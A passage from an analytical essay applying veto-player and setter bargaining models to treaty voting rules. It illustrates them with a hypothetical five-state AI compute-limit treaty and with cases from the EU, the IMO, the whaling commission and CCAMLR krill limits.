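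Yataganas and Tsebelis (2005) compared these rules in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe* by counting how many of all the possible groups of member states could pass a decision.

| Rule | Members | Groups able to pass a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before Nice | 15 | 7.8% |
| Nice | 15 | 8.2% |
| Nice | 25 | 3.6% |
| Convention draft | 25 | 22.5% |
| Signed constitution | 25 | about 10% |

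Almost all of the restriction under Nice came from the weighted votes. In the Union of 25, 1,204,448 groups of states met that condition, and the other two conditions ruled out only 712 of them. Those two conditions were nearly redundant, much like an absorbed veto player.

The same count for the five-state treaty gives 16 winning groups out of 32 if three votes are enough, six if four are needed, and one under unanimity. The count does not depend on what the states want, so a rule with more winning groups may not allow more change. With a fallback of 25 and the ideal points in the example, neither the four-vote rule nor unanimity allows any change, although the four-vote rule has six times as many winning groups.

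Yataganas and Tsebelis acknowledged this weakness. Even if few groups of states can win a vote, those groups may form very often when governments agree, and nobody yet knew how the new members would vote. Their count cannot support their conclusion that the Union would be unable to function under the Nice rules.

Tsebelis reports that Council decisions are unanimous more often than formal models predict, and suggests that officials win over dissenters by making a text narrower or less precise. A treaty that sets a compute limit of 24 could still leave the starting date, the exemptions and the method for counting training compute vague. D might accept a stricter limit if the rules around it were loose enough.

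A large core also gives more freedom to whoever interprets the rules. Yataganas and Tsebelis reason that courts and officials act first and legislators can then overrule them. An interpretation inside the core survives, because no sufficient majority can agree on a replacement. Suppose a technical body under the compute treaty could change the counting method so that a limit of 25 worked like one of 24. If the conference needed four votes to overrule it, the change would stand, and so would any other that put the effective limit between 23.5 and 25. A body that wanted a limit of 22 would do best to choose 23.5. If three votes were enough, only an effective limit of 24 would stand. States that insist on a high voting threshold to protect themselves from one another may therefore have less control over the technical body.

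### Identifying veto players and their preferences

It is close to common sense that actors use their vetoes to protect their interests. Ganghof (2003) therefore argued in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the hard part is showing who the veto players are and what they want. He gave the example of a study of pension reform that had to explain why a powerful British government made concessions. The study treated parts of the executive as separate players, so the theory still fitted the concessions. A researcher who can split or merge actors after seeing the result can nearly always find a veto player to explain it.

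Treaties make this easier, because their voting rules are in writing. Preferences are still hard to establish, because researchers often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain, which makes the explanation circular. Preferences can also change during the events under study. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain. Tsebelis attributed this to the ease with which single-party governments can act. Ganghof argued that the left-wing parties wanted the cuts because they had changed their minds about the effects of tax rates. If parties in coalitions had changed their minds as well, the number of veto players might not have mattered.

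The same could happen with a compute limit. A government's ideal point depends on what it believes a model trained with a given amount of compute can do. A serious accident could move all five ideal points down at once and end a deadlock without a change in the rules. The core is therefore best understood as describing what is possible while opinions stay as they are.

Ganghof also questioned the statistical evidence. Tsebelis had found that the most ideologically divided governments passed about one fewer labour law than single-party governments, but the result was not statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Tsebelis had also relied on experts' placement of parties on a general left-right scale. Ganghof suspected that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scale and kept the theory, so he doubted that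 its success proved much. He considered the theory more a coherent framework than a testable claim. That seems a fair description of how it works for the five states, because the results follow from their ideal points, which still have to be established separately.

His remaining objection is that veto players differ in how willing they are to compromise. He proposed a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that an actor will accept, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis's players accept any improvement on the status quo, however small, so their ratio is 1. An opposition party that fears helping the government look successful may have a lower one. If C had a ratio of 0.6 and the fallback were 25, it would accept only limits within 0.6 of its ideal point of 24. A could then get a limit of 23.4 at best, compared with 23 in the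 ordinary model. A government could be in C's position if its voters would punish it for giving way to a rival state. A government that badly wanted an agreement might have a ratio above 1.

### Parliaments and voters as veto players

A government that agrees to a new limit may still need approval at home. Any parliament or electorate that has to ratify the change is then also a veto player. *Reforming the equilibrium* (König and Finke 2007) reports that 15 of the 25 EU member states needed a simple parliamentary majority to ratify the proposed European constitution, six of them in both chambers. The other ten needed a larger majority, up to five-sixths in Denmark. Ten countries announced referendums. In 2005 about 55% of French voters and nearly 62% of Dutch voters rejected the text, and the rules of the Nice Treaty stayed in force.

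Absorption applies to domestic veto players too. Suppose three votes are enough to revise the compute limit, but C's vote counts only if its legislature ratifies the result. If the legislature's pivotal member has an ideal point of 23.8, between A's and C's, the winset stays at 23–25. If that member's ideal point is 24.8, the legislature accepts only limits from 24.6 to 25, and the winset shrinks to that range.

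C's government gains from needing its legislature's approval. A could otherwise propose 23, which is one step from the government's ideal point, but the legislature's veto keeps A from going below 24.6, which is 0.6 of a step away. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the paradox of weakness: a negotiator constrained at home can get a better deal abroad. It works only if the other states believe that the legislature would refuse, and it fails if the legislature is so opposed that no change can pass. A legislature with an ideal point of 25.5 would block every stricter limit, including the one C's government wants.

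König and Finke tested the influence of domestic veto players on the European constitution. They used 82 expert interviews to establish the positions of the 25 governments on 65 issues, and compared the signed text with the Nice treaty. The signed text kept the old rule on 33 issues and changed it on 32. They found that governments favouring the old rule tended to insist on it only when their voters or parliaments were also sceptical, whereas in the simplest version of the theory the old rule should survive wherever even one government prefers it. The governments' average gains alone correctly classified about two-thirds of the issues, and adding parliaments and voters raised this to 86%.

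Voters' views mattered even in countries that had not announced a referendum, which suggests that governments respond to public opinion without a formal vote. But the evidence comes from a single negotiation in which governments could trade one issue against another. König and Finke also had to estimate parliaments' positions from experts' ratings of political parties and voters' positions from opinion surveys, so Ganghof's doubts about measuring preferences apply here too.

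Putting the compute limit in an annex that the conference can revise without new ratification removes this domestic veto. In the example, C's legislature no longer has to agree, so the winset returns to 23–25. C's government also loses the protection the veto gave it, so A can again propose 23. A government that wants a moderately stricter limit may therefore have reason to prefer the slower procedure, which requires ratification.

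A legislature can regain its veto in other ways. If it foresees losing control, it may refuse to ratify the treaty or pass a law requiring the government to consult it before every vote. It may also have to approve the domestic rules that make a new limit enforceable.

The European constitution contained a compromise between full ratification and none. For most of the policy areas in its third part, government leaders could replace unanimity with qualified majority voting unless a national parliament objected within six months, as Yataganas and Tsebelis describe. Every parliament kept a veto, but doing nothing let the change through, whereas under ordinary ratification it blocks the change.

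## How changing the fallback moves the power to block

What a state gains by refusing a new compute limit depends on the limit that applies afterwards. Veto player theory and the setter model can be used together to work out the effect of changing the default rule. The comparison below changes only that rule. The five states keep their ideal points, and the limit in force on the day of the vote is always 25.

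### Four default rules

A persisting fallback keeps the existing limit until the parties replace it. A lapsing fallback ends the limit unless the parties renew it, as happened to the WTO's ban on digital customs duties. A scheduled fallback moves the limit to a set value on a set date unless the parties decide otherwise, which is how the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer phases out chemicals. A delegated fallback lets someone else, such as a technical body, set the limit when the parties cannot agree.

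Comparing these rules requires a number for each fallback. If the limit persists, the fallback is 25, meaning 10^25 FLOP. A lapse leaves no limit, so the comparison assigns it 28. This assumes that every state finds a lapse exactly as bad as a limit of 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the present one. The schedule tightens the limit to 23, and the technical body's value is 24.

The table gives the limit that results when A, the strictest state, or E, the loosest, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

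| Default rule | Fallback | Unanimity, A proposes | Unanimity, E proposes | Four of five, A proposes | Four of five, E proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Lapses | 28 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 26 |
| Tightens on schedule | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Technical body decides | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Every cell comes from the rule that a state with ideal point v accepts any limit between the fallback r and 2v − r.

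If the current limit of 25 persists when no revision passes, D accepts only 25, because that is its preferred limit, and E accepts nothing below 25. Either can therefore block a stricter limit under unanimity, and the two together can block it under the four-vote rule. Only E votes for its proposal of 26.

**Lapses.** E now accepts any limit from 24 to 28, because 2 × 26 − 28 = 24. The other four states accept wider ranges that include all of E's, so under unanimity the strictest limit A can get is 24. If E proposes, it gets its ideal point of 26, because every state prefers 26 to 28. Under the four-vote rule, A doesn't need E's vote. Of the states A does need, D is the hardest to satisfy, and it accepts limits down to 2 × 25 − 28 = 22, so A can get its ideal point of 23.

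If the limit tightens on schedule unless the parties agree otherwise, the fallback is 23, which is A's ideal point. A therefore accepts only 23, and under unanimity it blocks any looser limit. Under the four-vote rule, the others can pass a looser limit without A's vote. B, the next strictest, has an ideal point of 23.5 and accepts limits up to 2 × 23.5 − 23 = 24, so E proposes 24. If A proposes, or nobody does, the limit is 23.

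If the fallback is the technical body's number, 24, C accepts only 24, since 2 × 24 − 24 = 24. A and B want a stricter limit and D and E want a looser one, so a change in either direction gets only two votes. The body's number therefore stands under both voting rules.

The body in effect chooses the limit, but only within the core. If it sets a limit outside the core, the states can replace it, and the result can be the opposite of what the body wanted. Suppose the body sets 22 under the four-vote rule. B, C, D and E would all accept 25 instead (B because 22 and 25 are equally far from its preferred 23.5), so E can restore the old limit. If the body had set 23.5, the strictest limit in the core, that limit would have stood.

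The same applies to anyone who drafts a schedule. The schedule in the table ends at 23, half a step stricter than the strictest limit that can survive a four-vote rule. Because of that half step, E can obtain 24, whereas a schedule ending at 23.5 would have stayed in place. A fallback that is too strict helps whoever wants to undo it, for the same reason that a lapse helps a strict proposer.

European decisions on genetically modified crops come close to a delegated fallback. National governments vote on each authorisation, and a qualified majority can approve or reject it. In a proposal to amend the procedure, the European Commission reported that there had never been a qualified majority for or against. The decisions therefore fell to the Commission, which repeatedly made them without the support of most of the governments' weighted votes. Two groups of governments each had enough votes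 to block the other, but neither had any influence on the Commission's decision. The Commission itself wanted the procedure changed, which suggests that a technical body might not welcome such a power either, because it would be blamed for a choice that the states couldn't make.

### Who gains from refusing

Under unanimity, all five states have a veto in every row of the table, so D and E can block a limit of 24 whether the old limit persists or lapses. If it persists, blocking keeps the limit at 25, which they prefer. If it lapses, blocking leaves them with 28, which is three times as far from D's ideal point as 24 is and no better than 24 for E. Both therefore vote for 24 when the old limit lapses, although they would prefer to keep 25.

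Unanimity therefore protects a state only against outcomes worse than the fallback, which may itself be worse than what the state has now. A state should check the default rule before joining a treaty on the belief that nothing can change without its consent.

Nobody casts a veto in any of these cases, because the model's proposer never loses a vote. Cameron and McCarty (2004) concluded in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of research on the setter model, that the number of vetoes is no guide to how much power a veto gives. In the lapse row, E never votes no under unanimity, yet its veto is the only reason A gets 24 instead of 23.

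Cameron and McCarty call a president "rolled" when a bill passes that he would have vetoed if he could. The table contains two such cases, both under the four-vote rule. After a lapse, A obtains 23, three steps from E's ideal point, although E would have preferred no limit. After the scheduled tightening, E obtains 24, although A would have preferred to keep 23. In each case the losing state was the one that found the fallback most acceptable, and the four-vote rule let the others set a limit without its vote.

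In general, the state that the fallback harms least has the strongest bargaining position, provided that the others need its vote. A lapse leaves the limit two steps from E's ideal point and five steps from A's. A will vote for any limit from 18 to 28 to avoid a lapse, which leaves it in a weak bargaining position, while E can hold out for a limit of at least 24. The scheduled tightening reverses this because it does A no harm and harms E by three steps, so under unanimity A can refuse every proposal. Under the four-vote rule, a proposal has to satisfy B instead. The fallback harms B by half a step, so B will reject any limit looser than 24.

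A's fear of a lapse doesn't weaken it as proposer, because in the setter model A makes a single offer that the others must accept or reject. If the other states could make offers too, A's fear would weaken its position. Repeating the vote with the same proposer would not change the result if everyone's preferences are known, according to work by David Primo that Cameron and McCarty describe. However, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) finds that a proposer who can add side payments gets nearly its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, as long as there are enough rounds and no state has a veto.

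The choice of fallback can also make a veto work against the side it usually helps. If a measure lasts until a body votes to end it, a single member with a veto can prolong it. The legal scholar David Caron called this effect the "reverse veto", and the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was designed to exploit it.

### How bad is no limit?

The value of 28 for a lapse is a guess, so it is worth knowing which results depend on it.

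| Lapse treated as | Unanimity, A proposes | Four of five, A proposes | Either rule, E proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | 24 | 26 |
| 27 | 25 | 23 | 26 |
| 28 | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| 29 | 23 | 23 | 26 |
| 30 | 23 | 23 | 26 |

E's result doesn't change. Whenever a lapse is at least as bad as a limit of 26, E can propose 26 and everyone else will accept it. A's result under the four-vote rule is nearly as stable, because A gets its ideal point as long as a lapse counts as 27 or more.

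A's result under unanimity is the one most sensitive to the lapse value, r. The strictest limit that E accepts is 52 − r, so each step added to r makes A's limit one step stricter, until the limit reaches 23. When r is 27, A can only renew the existing limit of 25. Below 27, A can't renew it, because E would rather let it lapse. A strict state that expects to need unanimity should therefore want a limit that lapses only if it expects to be the proposer and the loosest state finds a lapse worse than 27. If E is the proposer, A ends up a full step worse off with a limit that lapses than with one that persists.

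The lapse value might change over time. Without a limit, the largest training runs would be as large as developers could afford, and at the growth rate Erben and colleagues reported, their size would rise by one step in about a year and a half. If governments judge a lapse by the size of the runs it would permit, a strict proposer does better by waiting, for as long as E still dislikes runs of that size.

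States may also disagree about how bad a lapse would be. Suppose A thinks a lapse is equivalent to a limit of 30 and E thinks it is equivalent to 27. Under unanimity, only E's opinion affects what A can obtain, and E will refuse anything below 2 × 26 − 27 = 25. E therefore gains by appearing unconcerned about a lapse. A can improve its position by convincing E that a lapse would be dangerous, which is easier to do with evidence about AI than by changing the voting clause.

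A lapse puts pressure only on states that would be worse off without the limit. If E's ideal point were 28, the fallback would suit it perfectly, and under unanimity it would reject every proposal and let the limit expire. Under the four-vote rule, A would still get 23, since it doesn't need E's vote. Before choosing a lapsing clause, the drafters therefore need to know whether the most reluctant party would be worse off without the limit.

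### The reversed vote

In an ordinary vote, the old limit stays in place unless enough states vote for a proposal to change it. A reversed vote shifts the burden to the proposal's opponents. The proposal becomes the reversion point and takes effect unless a set number of states votes to reject it.

If A proposes 23 when the limit is 25, the proposal fails under the ordinary four-vote rule because D and E refuse. Under a different rule, the proposal stands unless four states vote to reject it and restore 25. Only D and E vote to reject it, since C is indifferent and A and B are content, so the limit becomes 23. The states, their preferences and the four-vote threshold are the same under both rules, but the second rule produces a limit a hundred times stricter.

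If every state votes, a rule that requires k of n votes to reject a proposal is equivalent to one that requires n − k + 1 votes to approve it. For example, among five states, requiring four votes to reject is equivalent to requiring two to approve.

| Votes needed to reject | Equivalent votes to approve | Limit if A proposes | Limit if E proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 23 | 25 |
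| 4 of 5 | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23 | 26 |

E does badly until the last row because the other four states all prefer 25 to 26 and can reject its proposal. When rejection takes all five votes, any state can get the limit it proposes by not voting to reject it. The WTO uses this rule for rulings in trade disputes. Under the older trade agreement, the losing country could block a panel's report by objecting. Since 1995, members have adopted a report unless a party appeals or there is a consensus against it, which would have to include the country that won.

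A rule that lets two states out of five change the limit is unstable if every state may propose. After A has moved the limit to 23, E can propose 26. A, B and C would vote to reject it, but D prefers 26 to 23, so E's proposal stands. A can then propose 23 again, and only D and E would vote to reject it. The limit could swing between 23 and 26 at every meeting. A reversed vote with a high threshold for rejection therefore needs a single proposer, or some limit on how often anyone may propose.

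In the European Union, the Commission has the right to propose. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) applied a reversed vote to euro-area governments that the Council had found to be ignoring its recommendations on their budgets. The Commission had to recommend that such a government lodge a deposit of 0.2% of its annual GDP, and the Council was deemed to have adopted the recommendation unless a qualified majority rejected it within 10 days. A government can stop a penalty in an ordinary vote with a blocking minority, but under this rule it needs a qualified majority, which is much harder to get. Seikel (2016) argued that this seemingly technical change had shifted the balance of power between the Commission and the member states.

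The regulation also allowed a qualified majority in the Council to amend the Commission's recommendation. Suppose the five states can only reject a technical body's proposal and go back to 25, and rejection takes four votes. The body can then impose any limit from 22 to 25, even though 22 is stricter than any state wants. At 22, only C, D and E would vote to reject, because B is indifferent between 22 and 25. If four states can also replace the body's number with their own, B, C, D and E would replace 22 with something looser, and the strictest limit that survives is 23.5.

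*Delegation, Comitology, and the Separation of Powers in the European Union* (Ballmann, Epstein and O'Halloran, 2002) reaches the equivalent result for the detailed rules that the Commission issues to put European laws into practice. In their model, the Commission's measure stands unless a qualified majority of governments, then 62 of 87 weighted votes, agrees on a different one. A Commission with moderate views gets the measure it most prefers, while one with more extreme views has to move only as far as the nearest measure that a qualified majority can't replace.

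Governments had set up committees of national experts to oversee these measures, and Ballmann and colleagues found that in the model the committees could only help the Commission. In many cases a measure reaches the governments only if the committee refuses to approve it, so a committee that shares the Commission's views will let through a measure that the governments would have overturned. In the compute treaty, suppose the technical body proposes 22 and the states, if they were asked, would settle on 24. An expert committee whose deciding member has an ideal point of 22.5 prefers 22 to 24, so it doesn't refer the matter to the states. The limit of 22 then applies, and adding the committee has weakened the states' control over the technical body.

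Ballmann and colleagues took their example from textiles. In 1996 the Commission, with the oversight committee's approval, agreed to admit Chinese goods that exceeded the 1995 quota and to deduct them from the next year's quota. Portugal, which had voted against, went to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the decision in 1998 because the Commission had needed the Council's agreement. A single case proves little, and the model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The committees' records don't help much either. Committees sent only about 2% of proposals on to the Council, which the Council could cite as a sign that the committees had little influence. But Cameron and McCarty's point about vetoes applies here too, since a Commission that knew what a committee would refuse would rarely propose it.

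### When silence counts as consent

Requiring four approvals out of five and letting two rejections stop a change are equivalent rules only if every state votes. A state that doesn't vote counts as an opponent under the approval rule and as a supporter under the rejection rule. Suppose A proposes 23, B and C agree, D objects, and E doesn't respond. The proposal fails under the approval rule because it has only three votes, but stands under the rejection rule because only D objected.

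The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has relied on this difference for half a century. Under its older conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, such as two-thirds, had accepted it, which often took a long time. So the IMO devised "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a given date unless a specified number of parties objects first. For the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, objections from one-third of the parties, or from countries with 50% of the world's shipping tonnage, are enough to stop an amendment. Requiring one-third to object nearly mirrors requiring two-thirds to accept, but the two procedures work very differently because many governments don't respond under either. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, the IMO warns on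 its website that most amendments that needed explicit acceptance never took effect.

This became the subject of a dispute in October 2025, when IMO members met to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. The United States opposed the framework and, with Saudi Arabia's support, asked the meeting to switch to explicit acceptance. The American delegation said that tacit acceptance was a way to "stifle debate", while supporters of the framework replied that nobody had questioned the procedure until that day. Lloyd's List reported that China had voted for the framework on the Tuesday and seemed to favour explicit acceptance the next day. A government can apparently support a rule and still prefer a default that might stop it from taking effect.

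The text of the framework also depended on tacit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began just after the tacit acceptance period would have ended, which was at least 16 months after adoption. With explicit acceptance, some obligations might have fallen due before the framework was in force, so the switch could have made the framework unworkable without changing its content.

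The members never voted on the switch. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year* reports that Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting and the members agreed, by 57 votes to 49, to a one-year delay. Many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay. In December 2026 the members postponed the decision again, with further talks to come in 2027. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), a statement by a research organisation that favours the framework, says that most countries backed the core design and that differences with a handful of others held it up.

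Tacit acceptance begins only after the members have adopted an amendment by an ordinary vote. Until that vote succeeds, the fallback is that ships face no global price on emissions. The opponents wanted that outcome, so a postponement suits them as well as a rejection. A compute treaty could have the same gap. If its annex let a new limit take effect unless two states objected, but four of the five first had to adopt it, D and E could keep the limit at 25 by voting against adoption, without using their right to object. To remove that block, the proposal itself would have to take effect unless enough states objected, with no prior vote to adopt it. Some drafts of AI treaties have a version of this rule, with a thirty-day window.

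## What happened when votes on whale and krill limits failed

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has kept its commercial catch limits at zero since the 1980s because the states that want higher limits have never had enough votes to raise them. Members of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) have been unable to agree on two limits for the same krill fishery. One limit stayed in force and the other expired, because only one had an expiry date.

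### The vote that set whale catches at zero

Governments created the IWC in 1946 to conserve whale stocks and let the whaling industry develop in an orderly way. Its catch limits are in a Schedule to the whaling convention, which works like the annex of the compute treaty. Changing the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Members can also pass resolutions by simple majority, but these don't change the limits.

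This rule at first protected whaling. In 1980 the Seychelles proposed a ban on killing sperm whales, the last of the great whales that fleets still hunted widely. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported 14 votes in favour, six against and four abstentions. The 14 votes were 70% of those cast, one short of the 15 required.

Two years later, on 23 July 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the limit for every commercially hunted stock at zero. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight countries still had whaling industries, and all of them except Spain voted against the ban. The ban received 78% of the votes cast and needed three quarters. It would still have passed if Spain had voted no, since 24 to 8 is exactly three quarters, but it would have failed if two of the abstaining states had voted no instead.

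In return, the whaling states got a delay and higher quotas than the commission's Technical Committee had recommended. A speaker at a hearing in the US Congress (1982) called the victory "not cost-free" because the full commission repeatedly overturned the committee's low quotas for 1983 in the closing hours of the meeting. The ban would not start until the 1985–86 season. In Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, Earl Ferrers told the House of Lords that the limits for the coming seasons were still a significant reduction. Both accounts can be true if the quotas ended up below the previous year's but above the committee's advice. Neither account proves that anyone traded votes, though a side payment here would look like a delay and higher quotas.

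The British government described the decision as a suspension of whaling, and the commission committed to reviewing it by 1990. But paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule sets the limits at zero for the 1985–86 season and every season after it. If the members disagree at the review, or never finish it, the limit stays at zero.

### Keeping zero with a quarter of the votes

The table shows how many votes each side needed in three votes on changing the Schedule, leaving out abstentions.

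| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Needed to pass | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban on sperm whaling | 14 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 1982 | Zero limits on all commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 | 18 |

In 1982 the states that wanted a whaling ban needed 24 of the 32 votes to adopt it. By 2018 they needed only 18 of 68, just over a quarter, to keep it. The voting rule had not changed, but the ban now stayed in force if a vote failed, so the states that wanted to lift it needed three quarters of the votes.

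Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 in 2006 for a resolution declaring the ban "no longer necessary". Changing the limit would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so it stayed at zero. If the 1982 decision had been a ban that lapsed unless three quarters of the members renewed it, the 32 states that opposed the resolution would have been 17 votes short of renewing it.

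The setter model predicts this deadlock. When the limit is already zero, a state that wants no commercial whaling will reject any higher limit. No higher limit can pass while more than a quarter of the voting members hold that view.

In 2010 the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a deal that went beyond a quota. For an interim period of ten years, the members would set the ban aside and the whaling countries would accept limits. Japan was then killing whales under an exemption for scientific research, and Norway and Iceland under formal objections to the ban, so the plan's supporters expected it to reduce the number of whales killed substantially. Campaign groups pressed anti-whaling governments to refuse, and the members reached no agreement. The plan would have raised the legal limit above zero, but it may well have been an improvement on what was happening at sea. A government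 that cared only about the number of whales killed might have accepted, but one that had promised its voters to defend the ban would have suffered politically for doing so. Ganghof's sacrifice ratio measures this kind of reluctance to compromise.

### Japan's defeat and withdrawal

In September 2018 Japan proposed a package it called the "Way Forward". It combined a Schedule amendment, which needed three quarters of the votes, with a resolution that would take effect only if the amendment passed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018*, 2018). The package would have set catch limits, created a committee on sustainable whaling and lowered the majority needed for future Schedule amendments to more than half, according to the Bulletin's report on the previous day's session. Japan argued that whale stocks had recovered enough to allow hunting. The package lost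 by 27 votes to 41, with Russia and South Korea abstaining.

Japan would have lost this vote even under a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule did not decide it. The coalition that opposed whaling had grown since 2006 and no longer depended on the rule, although a future majority for whaling would still need three-quarters of the votes.

Japan's decision to hold the vote doesn't fit the setter model, in which a proposer who knows the others' preferences never loses. Japan could see that about 27 states were on its side, because members had adopted a declaration reaffirming the ban by 40 votes to 27 the day before. A public defeat may still have been useful, because it gave the government a reason to leave that it could explain at home.

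Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, and it took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day its fleet resumed commercial whaling in Japanese waters. Japan also gave up its research whaling in the Antarctic, which had depended on an exemption in the convention. The failed vote therefore left Japan with a choice between a limit of zero with the research exemption and commercial whaling close to home without it, and it preferred the second. Neither model includes this choice unless the value of leaving is added to the fallback.

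Japan also lost its vote when it left the IWC. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, members backed the ban by 37 votes to 12. Japan could not take part, as the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency notes in *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. At the same meeting, members narrowly rejected a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which also needed a Schedule amendment. Even without Japan, opponents of further restrictions could gather just over a quarter of the votes. Under the three-quarters rule, each side can block the other's changes, so the ban stays in place and the sanctuary is not created.

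### Two limits on the krill fishery

CCAMLR makes decisions about the seas around Antarctica by consensus, so any of its 27 members (26 states and the European Union) can block a proposal. Its convention's objective is conservation, which it defines to include "rational use". One of the main disputes is over krill, small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat and that companies process into omega-3 supplements and animal feed. Most krill fishing takes place in an Atlantic region called Area 48, and the disputed limits cover four of its subareas, 48.1 to 48.4.

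Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01 (2024)*, the krill catch limit in Area 48 is 5.61 million tonnes a season, but fleets may take only 620,000 tonnes until the members agree how to divide the total among smaller areas. This lower limit, called the trigger level, dates from 1991. It is the sum of the largest catch that fleets had ever taken in each subarea, according to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026), so it isn't an estimate of how much fishing the stock can bear. The trigger level has no expiry date and stays in force for as long as the members disagree.

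In 2009 the members added a measure to prevent boats from taking the whole trigger amount in a few places where penguins and seals feed. It capped the catch at 25% of the trigger in Subarea 48.1, around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45% each in Subareas 48.2 and 48.3, and 15% in Subarea 48.4. The caps add up to 130% to give the fleet some flexibility.

Unlike the trigger, these ceilings were set to expire after the 2010/11 season in CCAMLR's original 2009 text. Members then renewed them six times, according to the history in CCAMLR's *Interim distribution of the trigger level in the fishery for Euphausia superba* (2023). The renewals lasted between two and five years until 2021, and one year each after that. The final version, CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 51-07 (2023)*, set the ceilings to expire at the end of the 2023/24 season unless members agreed on an update or replacement.

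### The ceilings expire

At the October 2024 meeting, negotiators discussed a package that linked krill fishing to a marine protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula. According to CCAMLR's preliminary report, most members could accept a one-year renewal of the ceilings followed by a three-year trial with higher catches, if members also agreed on the protected area. China saw no need to link the two. When the package failed, the chair proposed renewing the ceilings for one more season, found no consensus and announced that the ceilings would expire.

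Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024) and Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy's *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (2024) both attribute the blocked renewal to China and Russia. Australia and the United States later blamed "one Member" without naming it. Russia had argued that the ceilings contained no catch limit of their own, so the trigger already provided the necessary caution.

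China said it had not requested the expiry, which it called "a natural outcome of its text". That was legally correct. A state that wants to end a limit that has an expiry date only has to decline to renew it, and it can attribute the result to a clause that everyone accepted.

### Where the fleet went

The next season was the first since 2009 without separate limits for each subarea. The first column of figures below shows the expired percentages in tonnes.

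| Subarea | Expired ceiling | Catch, 2023/24 | Catch, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1 (Antarctic Peninsula) | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| 48.2 (South Orkney Islands) | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| 48.3 (South Georgia) | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| All of Area 48 | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The catch off the Antarctic Peninsula more than doubled. Boats had reached the old ceiling there by the end of May 2025 and took another 179,000 tonnes between June and the fishery's early closure. *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* (2025), by ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups, gives the closing date as 1 August, four months before the season's normal end. The fleet had reached the trigger for the first time and overshot it by 4,917 tonnes.

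CCAMLR's Scientific Committee, which advises the members, concluded that the high catches in Subarea 48.1 could not have occurred under the old ceilings, though sea ice and shifts in the krill population may also have influenced where boats fished. Earlier catches suggest that the ceiling was the main constraint. In each of the twelve seasons from 2012/13 to 2023/24, the fleet took between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes there, close to the ceiling of 155,000. In the first season without the ceiling, it took 359,000 tonnes. Sea ice also varied during the earlier twelve seasons, but the catch never came close to 359,000 tonnes.

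Norway and China gained the most access. In 2024/25 Norwegian boats took 171,003 tonnes in Subarea 48.1 and Chinese boats took 160,344, so each fleet exceeded the previous ceiling for all countries combined. Bloom and colleagues note that China had been pushing for a higher overall limit and had built two vessels with highly efficient continuous-fishing equipment. Without ceilings, such vessels can stay where the krill is densest.

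Norway had supported spreading the catch, yet its boats took advantage of the lapse as much as China's did. Their share of the total still fell. One Norwegian company, Aker QRILL, took about 63% of the catch in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so its catch rose by only about 11,000 tonnes while the total rose by about 127,000. Other fleets, of which China's was by far the largest, took most of the increase. This doesn't prove that the lapse caused China's gain, since China might have expanded anyway, but China had opposed renewal and had no visible losses from the lapse.

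Not every fleet fished as freely as the legal fallback allowed. Chile reported that its industry had voluntarily left Subarea 48.1 once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. Some members said the krill companies' association had not kept a wider promise to follow the old distribution, although China said all vessels had respected the association's voluntary restricted zones.

### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

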